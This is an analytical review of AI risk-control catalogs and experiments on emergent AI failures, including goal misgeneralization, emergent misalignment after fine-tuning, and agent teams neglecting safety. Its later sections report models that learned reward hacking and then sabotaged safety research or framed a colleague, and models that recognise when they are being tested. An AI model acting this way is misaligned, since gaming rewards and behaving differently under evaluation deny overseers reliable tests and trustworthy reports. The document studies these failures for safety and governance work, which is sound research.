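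| Singapore's framework | Scan outside files for threats | Human confirmation of irreversible actions; recoverable copies of files | Stress tests before deployment |

Roughly sorted, somewhat more than half of the Singaporean catalog's 88 controls block a particular named pathway, about a third limit harm whatever its cause, and only a handful require anyone to look for hazards. Another reader might classify a dozen controls differently, but the groups would probably keep the same order by size. NIST's 11 sample controls are spread more evenly among these groups, although NIST's method ties the selection of controls to known attacks.

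Some items fit none of the columns. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), the first control in each of the first two domains requires organisations to "establish, document, approve, communicate, apply, evaluate and maintain" a set of policies. An organisation could do all this without changing how any of its AI systems behaves. The controls in ISO/IEC 42001 also concern policies, responsibilities, resources and assessments much more than technical barriers.

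The premise is about half right. Most technical controls are based on a known pathway to harm, but some, such as least privilege, also limit harm from other causes.

### A purchasing agent goes through the checklist

The imaginary stock agent shows how much this helps. Suppose the shops trained it on their old purchasing records, which fit both "buy from the cheapest approved supplier" and "buy from the cheapest supplier" equally well, and the agent learned the second rule. Suppose also that it places 40 orders a day at an average of $800, and that two of them go to unapproved suppliers.

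The Singaporean register's broad entry on insufficient alignment covers this failure, but a team might score the risk too low to keep the entry. In their worked example of a research assistant, Khoo and colleagues dropped it after giving it the lowest possible likelihood because the task was narrow, and buying stock is also a narrow task. The team would probably keep the entry on unauthorised business transactions, since the agent spends money.

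The company could adopt the usual controls anyway. Each has a strict version that would deal with the problem, but an assessor could reasonably accept a looser one.

| Control | Loose version, which misses the problem | Strict version | What the strict version does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | The agent can place orders but cannot change payment details | The ordering system rejects any supplier that is not on the approved list | Prevents the purchase |
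| Logging | Staff store every order and check a sample for errors | Staff compare the suppliers in the log with the approved list | Detects the purchase afterwards |
| Approval threshold | A manager approves orders above $5,000 | A manager approves the first order from any new supplier | Prevents the purchase, if the manager checks |
| Pre-release testing | Developers replay old orders | Developers add cases in which the cheapest supplier is unapproved | Detects the fault before launch |
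| Data checks | Developers confirm that the records are accurate and genuine | Developers check whether price alone explains every past choice | Detects the fault before training |
| Spending limit | The company caps total spending per day | The company caps spending with each new supplier | Limits the harm |

The access limit does the most good. Under least privilege, a company could let the agent use the ordering system, which it needs for its job, or let it order only from approved suppliers. The narrower permission blocks every order from an unapproved supplier. The company only has to know its own rule about suppliers and enforce it in software that the agent can't change, without foreseeing what the agent will learn. The same limit would stop a dishonest employee or a hacked account.

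Logging works more slowly. If staff review the log once a week and each order has a one in ten chance of being sampled, they have about a 77% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁴) of seeing at least one of the week's 14 bad orders. They must also notice that the supplier is unapproved, and by then the shops may have sold the goods. The Singaporean catalog also recommends automatic alerts when an agent's behaviour drifts past set thresholds. An alert on spending would not go off, because the agent is saving money, but an alert on new supplier names would go off on the first day.

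Approval has a similar weakness, since an average order is far below the $5,000 threshold. Khoo and colleagues include a stricter item, which requires a user to confirm every business transaction. That could stop the bad orders, but a manager would have to confirm 40 orders a day and, after approving hundreds of good ones, may stop reading the supplier's name.

The result of pre-release testing depends on which cases the developers try. If they replay old orders, the agent will score perfectly, because both rules give the same answer on every one. Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite published tests of an early version of GPT-4 in which results varied sharply with the test conditions. Researchers put an email address into the model's input and then tried to make the model reveal it. When the prompt contained no example of a disclosure, the model disclosed the address in 0% of trials, and a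 developer who ran only that test would have concluded that the model was safe. The model disclosed the address in 51% of trials after one example and in 84% after three.

Data checks would probably miss the fault too. NIST proposes controls on where data comes from and whether inputs are valid, and the purchasing records would pass both because they are genuine. Bregkou mentions a control on the relevance of training data, which comes closer to catching the fault, but someone would still have to notice that the records contain no orders where the cheapest supplier was off limits.

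The example supports checklists more than their critics might expect, because one common item prevents the harm. But only the strict version of that item does so, and the catalogs let the company choose which version to use. In most rows of the table, someone has to realise that a supplier's status matters and that the agent might ignore it, which is a small piece of hazard analysis even when it is done as part of filling in a form.

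The access limit also works unusually well here because the company's rule is a simple list of names. No ordering system can enforce an instruction to avoid goods that will disappoint customers. The limit doesn't correct what the agent has learned either, so the agent will still pick the cheapest approved supplier on a day when a sensible buyer would pay more for fresher food.

### Studies that compare catalogs with lists of risks

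Researchers have looked for gaps more systematically by matching catalogs against lists of risks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared 18 frameworks, including laws, standards and academic risk lists, with eight categories of AI risk. For each framework and category, they recorded whether any risk in the category had a close match in the framework, only a weaker match, or none.

Security and misuse had a close match in 11 of the 18 frameworks. Agentic AI, a category that includes emergent behaviour among several agents, had a close match in only five. The EU's AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide separate from the overlays, had weaker matches for agentic AI, and the remaining 11 frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, had none. Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute the gap to timing, because lawmakers and standards bodies finished the binding frameworks before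 or while agents were coming into wide use.

The method has several weaknesses. The company's auditors did the matching by hand, using the company's own categories, and they call the results tentative. Their employer sells audits, so it benefits if existing frameworks look insufficient. The results are also not entirely consistent, because the text lists four frameworks as directly covering agents, while the table also shows a close match for a fifth, an academic list from 2024. Since a single close match fills a cell, the table may overstate coverage.

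The choice of categories also affects what counts as a gap. The purchasing agent's failure could fall under agentic AI, where ISO/IEC 42001 has no match. It could equally fall under reliability, which in this taxonomy includes "alignment with expected behavior". Galdon Clavell and colleagues found close matches for reliability in nine frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001. So a framework with little coverage of agents may still cover the failures that agents have. But the shop's developers could not work out which orders to test from a match on a topic as broad as reliability.

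Bregkou's mapping for the CSA leads to a different ranking of the frameworks because it is based on how well they cover the CSA's own controls. ISO/IEC 42001, which appeared to have nothing on agents when compared with the other list, fully covers 59% of the CSA's 247 items and completely lacks only 2%. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its supplement on generative AI together lack 45%, which Bregkou attributes to their being risk frameworks and not control catalogs.

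Both papers measure other frameworks against their own, which can't reveal a risk that their own list omits. Galdon Clavell and colleagues recognised this problem and ran one check in the opposite direction, looking in their taxonomy for each of the 12 risk areas in NIST's supplement on generative AI. The taxonomy covered seven directly and four partially, but did not cover intellectual property.

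Other reviews of the texts reach similar conclusions about agents. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act contain no references to "agent" or "agentic". *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that the NIST framework lacks detail on how to apply it to agents, and that no current framework establishes who is liable when agents fail to coordinate. The absence of these words is only weak evidence that protections are missing, since a rule on access or logging restrains agents even if it doesn't mention them. The finding on liability is harder to dismiss, because general safeguards don't determine who is liable.

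### A catalog that does not claim to be complete

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines systems in which several AI agents interact and takes a more modest approach to listing controls. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, prepared the study for the Australian government and released it in August. For each type of failure, Reid and colleagues offer a "repertoire" of possible controls. They do not prescribe any of them and say that the selection is not exhaustive.

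Their reason is that the right choice depends on the use. A company might use few controls in a low-stakes system and accept frequent small errors, while the same type of failure in a high-stakes system would justify many controls. They divide the controls by function. Prevention controls act before a failure, and recovery controls detect a failure under way and limit its consequences. Assurance activities check that these controls work, while foundational controls, such as agent identities and shared records, provide what the others need.

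Failures that arise from interaction between agents are hard for any one company's checklist to catch. If the shops' agent and a supplier's pricing agent drive up a price by reacting to each other, each company could still satisfy every item on its own list, because neither agent breaks a rule and each company's logs show only its own side. Reid and colleagues warn of failures that "no single organisation's controls can reach". They sort systems by who governs the agents: one organisation, several under shared rules, or nobody in particular. As governance becomes less centralised, useful controls depend more on agreements and infrastructure that no single company can provide.

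This gap probably matters less now than it may in a few years. Reid and colleagues conclude from interviews with a selection of companies that organisations rarely connect agents to each other on purpose, and that most customer-facing agents have narrow tasks and strict limits. They expect agents to interact across company boundaries much more as their use spreads.

A repertoire avoids giving a company false confidence that it has covered everything, but an auditor can't mark any part of it as unmet. A careless company could pick the cheapest options and correctly say that the study left the choice to it. Khoo and colleagues instead end with specific controls that a team must adopt or adapt. Their list is easier to enforce but leaves less room to fit controls to the system. A regulator could use the repertoire as a rule only if companies also had to justify their selections.

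### Catalogs written for security

Defenders of these catalogs can reply that many of them were never about misaligned goals. This is clearly true of NIST's overlays, whose stated focus is the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. NIST describes them as an optional starting point for cybersecurity. The same is true of *SAFE-AI*, a related framework from MITRE, a US research organisation. In it, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) match threats against AI to controls in NIST's general catalog and exclude reliability as "not directly related" to security. They add that accidental threats can have similar consequences and deserve attention, but they focus on adversaries. It is therefore unfair to fault such a list for omitting goal misgeneralization.

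The reply is weaker for the other catalogs. Bregkou calls the CSA's matrix the most comprehensive framework available for building trustworthy AI, which is a much broader claim than that it covers security. The Singaporean framework explicitly covers safety and has an entry on misalignment. Where the reply holds, it also limits what a completed checklist can prove. An organisation that has met every item in a security catalog has evidence about attacks, and a lawmaker who accepted this as evidence of safety in general would be misusing the catalog.

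A checklist can include practices aimed at emergent failures. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is a set of practices written at the University of California, Berkeley, mainly for companies that develop the largest models. The practices include hostile testing to look for "emergent properties" and keeping track of risks such as badly specified objectives, even when nobody can yet measure them. They also include procedures to recover from a previously unknown risk and ways to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly.

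None of these items could block a particular emergent failure. They require either a general safeguard or a search, and a search raises the same difficulty that Coglianese and Lazer found with judging plans.

The CSA is now trying to write items of this kind that an auditor can test. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* announces an extension of the matrix to cover loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour, which it distinguishes from "traditional enterprise incidents". According to Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026), the CSA planned to write auditable controls for these scenarios by September 2026 and develop ways to check them by the end of the year. Pilot assessments are due in the first half of 2027. The April announcement included no text for the controls.

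## Experiments on AI failures that nobody specified in advance

An auditor can check a control on uncontrolled system behaviour only if the control describes that behaviour. Most examples come from laboratory experiments, because researchers can train a system in a known way, change its surroundings and watch what it does. Three things about each failure matter for checklists: whether a list written a year earlier could have named it, whether a generic item such as testing before release would have caught it, and whether anyone has since found a fix that a list could include.

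### A game agent that ran past the coin

The first experiments on goal misgeneralization used video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a game that generates new levels automatically:

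1. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the level. Nothing else earns anything.
2. In every training level, the coin is at the far right, next to a wall. The agent becomes good at getting there.
3. The researchers then move the coin to a random place that the agent can reach.
4. The agent still avoids the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignores the coin and runs to the right-hand end.

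The reward was correct throughout, but "go to the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward in training, much as two buying rules fitted the imaginary stock agent's records. The agent learned the wrong goal, "run to the right".

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall by making that wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates how promising a situation is, gave its highest scores to positions beside the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those scores. Two parts of the agent had therefore learned different wrong goals, though both were trained with the same correct reward.

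Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some goal, and p_dev(τ) its probability if the agent is following a fixed pattern with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, this comparison put the probability of goal pursuit at 99.99% for an agent that headed for the goal's old location, and at about 7% for one that had memorised a route and got lost when it started somewhere else. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

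A simple success rate can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on a later fix, an agent with standard training picked up the coin in 59% of the test levels because the coin often lay in its way. A baseline agent picked it up in 55.5%, and *CoinRun* suggests that the small difference came from avoiding monsters and lava.

The remedy was more varied training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. But the variety needed differs from case to case. In a maze game, an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

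*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports similar failures in other kinds of system. The researchers gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknown numbers, each of which the model asked for before answering. When they asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question first. Another agent had learned to follow an expert partner through a course. When paired with a partner that took the wrong route, it kept following and losing points, although it could see its own score. Shah and colleagues did not design that second failure, but they acknowledge that they built many of their examples on purpose, so the collection gives little idea of how often such failures happen.

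A checklist from 2020 could have named this failure in general terms, because other researchers had already proposed the maze test and a similar one in which an agent learns to hoard keys instead of opening chests. A generic item requiring tests in unfamiliar conditions would have caught the CoinRun problem if the tester had thought to move the coin. The fix, varying the training data, has the same limitation. It is easy to put on a checklist, but Shah and colleagues see the core difficulty as anticipating every kind of variety that will matter.

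### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered a stranger failure in language models, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (gave the finished model some extra training) on coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues recount in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The insecure code alone doesn't explain this, because the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

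Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct and incorrect answers, and trained separate versions of GPT-4o on the correct and incorrect sets. They then tested each version on 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice showed no such change. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect, even though the model received only a score and had no bad answers to copy.

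Harmless training data can also lead to misaligned answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became more likely to give misaligned answers. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

Other results suggest the effect is less general than these examples imply. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from ordinary human-written data only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers fine-tuned six smaller models on an equal mix of harmful advice and ordinary chat. Only one became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. Rates are also hard to compare across papers because they depend on the questions, the judge and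 the thresholds, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues found in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

Nobody could reasonably have expected a checklist from early 2024 to warn that odd musical tastes might make a model malicious. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. But the same checklist could have included a general warning about fine-tuning, because a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, cited in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), showed that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training.

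A company that took the warning seriously would have tested its model again after fine-tuning, as NIST's item on analysing the impact of changes might prompt it to do, but whether it found a problem would have depended on the test. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, gave their misaligned models a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong sign of a problem. The models' handling of harmful requests had hardly changed, but they were giving harmful answers to harmless questions, which the standard test did not include.

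### Two explanations of the spread

One explanation is that narrow training activates a character the model could already play. Wang and colleagues looked for this character with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into millions of features. They selected the thousand features whose activity increased most after bad training, then identified ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. They named the most important one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

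Later work supports this account in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four open models to web texts about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* examined a single model and found that removing the persona component throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

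Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal response to each of 822 chat prompts was to its response to the planned training data. After fine-tuning, the prompts furthest from the training data drew the least harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Changing the data's format, by rewriting bad advice as code or insecure code as advice, reduced the effect of fine-tuning by about half on average.

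Both accounts could be partly right, since a villain feature might respond most strongly to prompts that resemble the training data. But they suggest different checklist items. If a shared persona is the cause, a developer could monitor one feature in every fine-tuned model, whereas if the effect depends on the data, the developer needs to analyze each new dataset. Li and colleagues report that a correction derived from one misaligned model made another, trained on different data, considerably worse, which is one reason for caution about relying on a shared feature.

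### From cheating on tests to wider misalignment

Few developers would deliberately train a product on insecure code, but many use reinforcement learning on coding tasks where a model can cheat by earning a high score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that learned to reward hack in the company's production training environments. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the study as finding that the models went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety research.

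Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They collected 103 coding problems and changed the tests to require wrong answers, so the model had to cheat to pass. It could end the program before the tests ran or return the outputs the tests expected. The researchers described these tricks in the model's instructions, as MacDiarmid and colleagues had done, so neither experiment shows a model discovering all its cheats unaided. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time, and their misalignment had risen along with the hacking. In one test, the model played a trading assistant that could gain influence by inventing a compliance violation and blaming a human colleague.

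Results differ between experiments. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception but no broad misalignment. These differences make it hard for a developer to know how much wider misbehaviour to expect from a given amount of cheating.

Any competent list from 2024 could have included reward hacking, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as long recognised in classical reinforcement learning. The spread from reward hacking to unrelated misbehaviour was new. But Wang and colleagues had published their finding about deception by June 2025, so a list written five months before Anthropic's study could have included at least part of that spread.

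A conventional checklist item, fixing the tests to stop cheating, would also have helped. Jose and Stastny trained some models on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed, and these models did not show the rise in misalignment, so a developer who closed the loopholes would have prevented the wider failure without knowing that it existed. However, it is difficult to do this thoroughly enough. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that models could pick up reward hacking when as little as 1% of their earlier training examples contained it. The behavior then reappeared during reinforcement learning and spread to other kinds of task.

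### Fixes that arrive after the failure

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a simple remedy for emergent misalignment. After training a model on insecure code, they trained it further on good examples, and 200 of them were enough to suppress the misbehaviour fully. Rao and colleagues at first saw a different model recover even faster, after about 40 examples of sound financial advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. This suggests that the remedy may not transfer reliably, though it doesn't refute OpenAI's result.

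Inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues published in October 2025, changes the training instead of repairing the model afterwards. The developer trains the model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction when the model goes into use. In a toy example, the researchers trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Once they removed the instruction, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model as a whole.

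The same method sharply reduced emergent misalignment. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", worked for models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention the unwanted trait did not work. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, telling the model during training that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" kept misalignment close to that of models that never learned to hack. But they note that another replication found no measurable benefit in the models tested.

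A checklist could have included this item by the end of 2025, but it would soon have needed revision. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that some instructions brought the misbehaviour back. In April 2026, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) showed that even a harmless instruction such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" could bring it back. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the same work also found that some misalignment remained after two other remedies, mixing in good data and retraining on good data afterwards. By June, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) was testing an extra training step meant to fix the problem.

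Researchers have also tried adding the protection earlier in training, with mixed results. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) added it at a stage before the final training and cut misalignment outside the training topic from 41% to 17%. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model gave the desired opinions when questioned and maintained them when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on such documents.

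An item worded only as "teach the model that reward hacking is acceptable" would cover both the instruction that worked and the documents that backfired. An assessor who checked the model's stated opinions would have passed the version that made things worse. A catalog revised every January would have recommended inoculation prompting at the start of 2026 and omitted the April finding until 2027.

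### Teams of agents and the safety lead

Some failures appear only when several agents work together. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 business and software tasks. The teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at following ethical specifications. Seven months later, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why and looked for remedies.

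In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost at or below $1,000. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget allowed treatment for only 14, so no program could meet both requirements and the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

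The experiment compared a single agent doing all the work with a team in which a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company could not have predicted how a team would perform from good results by a single agent, or even by a team on another task.

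Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts and were less likely to test the finished program or try to fix a harm they noticed. The table shows each arrangement's gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught. The right-hand column shows how much of that gain remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix.

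| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 3 |
| Safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one coding agent with responsibility for the whole system and authority to change any file. The safety document was a specification of the system's safety requirements. The manager wrote it before dividing up the work, and every coding agent received it along with its task. The document did not lead to more testing, but it seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy on both tasks, although on the news task it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

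Several plausible alternatives did not reliably help. Agents reviewed each other's work, in some versions with explicit instructions to look for safety problems across the system. In another version, every coding agent was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The group chat helped somewhat with two of the models but was unreliable overall.

The explanation has weaker support than the remedies. The AI model that read the transcripts and recorded who had tested what also had access to the outcome of each run. This could have made the link look stronger, even though the model was instructed to rely on quotations from the transcripts. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All five models also came from one company.

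These results somewhat favour organisational remedies over specific ones. A safety lead does not need to know in advance which part of a program will fail, and a company can put "appoint a safety lead" on a checklist as easily as "review each other's work". Only an experiment showed that appointing a lead helped and that reviewing each other's work did not. But the agents' instructions already stated the safety goal, and the lead made sure that somebody acted on it. If nobody has stated the goal or recognised that a harm is possible, a lead has much less information to act on.

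A 2025 checklist could have named diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in human bystanders since the 1960s. An item requiring someone outside the team to test the finished program would probably have exposed the missed cases. But nobody could have specified in advance which model would have the problem on which task.

### How unforeseen these failures were

A sceptic can reasonably object that researchers predicted many of these failures. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of concerns like goal misgeneralization to at least 2016, five years before their experiments. Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is an ordinary, predictable result of training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

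"Unforeseen" is indeed a matter of degree, but a prediction helps a checklist only if people can use it to decide what to do differently. A tester warned that "the agent may learn the wrong goal" still wouldn't know to move the coin, and a company warned that "fine-tuning may weaken safety" could run the standard test that Rao and colleagues found uninformative. The predictions of Li and colleagues are specific enough to guide testing, since they indicate which questions are most likely to draw harmful answers. But they came more than a year after the accidental discovery, once researchers knew what to predict.

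The experiments therefore support the second premise of the argument against checklists, that capable AI systems fail through pathways nobody has listed, if "listed" means described in enough detail to test for. They provide little evidence on the fourth premise, that such pathways cause a substantial share of the harm. Researchers chose most of these tasks because they expected something to go wrong, so the failure rates cannot be used to estimate u, the share of harm from unlisted pathways, in any real business.

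## Can emergent failures be measured well enough to regulate by outcome?

A performance standard for AI would require knowing how often a system fails in ordinary use, which laboratory experiments cannot establish. Coglianese and Lazer recommend such standards where a regulator can measure harm cheaply. Rare failures are expensive to measure in any technology, and AI adds further difficulties.

### Counting rare failures

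Suppose a regulator allows one serious failure per million uses, and a developer runs n trials without seeing any. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the developer can rule out any rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

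For small p, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1%. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million.

At 40 orders a day, the imaginary stock agent would take 205 years to place three million. Simulating the orders would be much faster, but someone has to judge them. At five minutes per order, human reviewers would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. An AI grader would be quicker, but if it missed half the failures, the developer would need six million trials to show the same thing.

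### Trials that resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use. A developer could reach three million trials by asking 10,000 questions 300 times each. If some questions always cause the failure and the rest never do, the repetitions add no information, and finding no failures rules out only rates above 3 in 10,000.

Making the trials representative is harder. Let s be the share of real use that differs from every test in a way that affects the failure. The trials reveal nothing about this share, in which the system might fail every time, so the overall failure rate could be as high as about

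3/n + s

More trials shrink the first term but do not change s. To show that the total is below one in a million, the developer must already know that s is below one in a million.

If the shops' developers replayed three million old orders, the stock agent would make no mistakes, and the rule of three would put its failure rate at no more than one in a million. That limit applies only to orders like the old ones. In live use, the agent sends two of its 40 daily orders to unapproved suppliers, a failure rate of 5%.

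A random sample of real use would solve this problem, because it would include unapproved suppliers in the right proportion even if nobody had thought of them. But before release there is no real use to sample, so testers have to construct the cases and decide which features to vary, and an emergent failure depends on a feature nobody has listed. After release, a sample goes out of date as customers find new uses for the system.

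### A proposal for statistical certification

In April 2026, two researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem proposed a way to regulate AI by its failure rate. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that the major AI laws and frameworks demand acceptable risk without giving a number for it. They would separate the political decision about how much risk to accept from the technical work of measuring it. Their example is a camera system that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian:

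1. The regulator sets a maximum failure probability, δ, and a domain of conditions, ε, in which the limit applies. For the camera, ε might cover glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise.
2. The developer selects images in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian.
3. Software makes many slightly altered copies of each image within ε, and records the system's highest confidence in a wrong answer.
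4. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the software uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
5. It averages the estimates across images, adds a margin for sampling error, and issues a certificate if the total is no higher than δ.

One advantage of the proposal is that society would have to state publicly what failure rate it accepts, as it does implicitly when it sets a speed limit. Another is that an independent laboratory could repeat the test without seeing inside the model, and a failed repeat would invalidate the certificate. Levy and Perl present the braking case as a proof of concept and have not certified a real system.

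They take their value of δ from aviation, where a critical function may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They say that a formula called Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't give the result. For a margin of error t and confidence 1 − α, the formula gives

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

With 99% confidence and a margin of one in a billion, the formula requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ test images. A computer that tested a million images per second would need about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative. The reasoning behind the rule of three requires far fewer trials, about 4.6 billion without a failure at 99% confidence, but it still assumes that the trials are representative.

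The bell curve in step 4 lets the developer estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe, but a good fit to the sample is weak evidence that the curve is accurate for such rare events. On a normal curve, an event with a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of 1,000 rarely reaches four. In one check on a language model, the method estimated robustness at 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That is close enough for most purposes, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than one in a billion. Language models also often fail the test for a normal distribution when the alterations are typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds.

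Emergent failures cause a more basic problem, because the regulator has to define the domain ε. Levy and Perl say that their certificate does not cover conditions outside this domain, and that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness inside it. If ε for the coin-seeking game agent had included new enemies and obstacles but kept the coin at the right-hand end, the agent could have earned a certificate. Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that switches the system to a safe mode when conditions leave the certified domain. This is a sensible safeguard for cases such as a car camera in heavy snow, but for the stock agent, somebody would first have to realise that an unapproved supplier lies outside the domain.

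Aviation's failure limit is an outcome, but much of the confidence that software meets it comes from rules about how the software is developed. Testing alone would take too long, since a single aircraft would need about 340,000 years to fly three billion hours without a failure. According to Levy and Perl, the industry's software standard, DO-178, requires developers to follow a fully traceable process from requirements to finished code.

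### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Some AI models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest.

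These scores show what a model can do when a researcher asks it directly. Rates of unprompted recognition vary widely between tests. According to the overview *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. *EvalDetectBench* cites another measurement, from Anthropic's report on the same model, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

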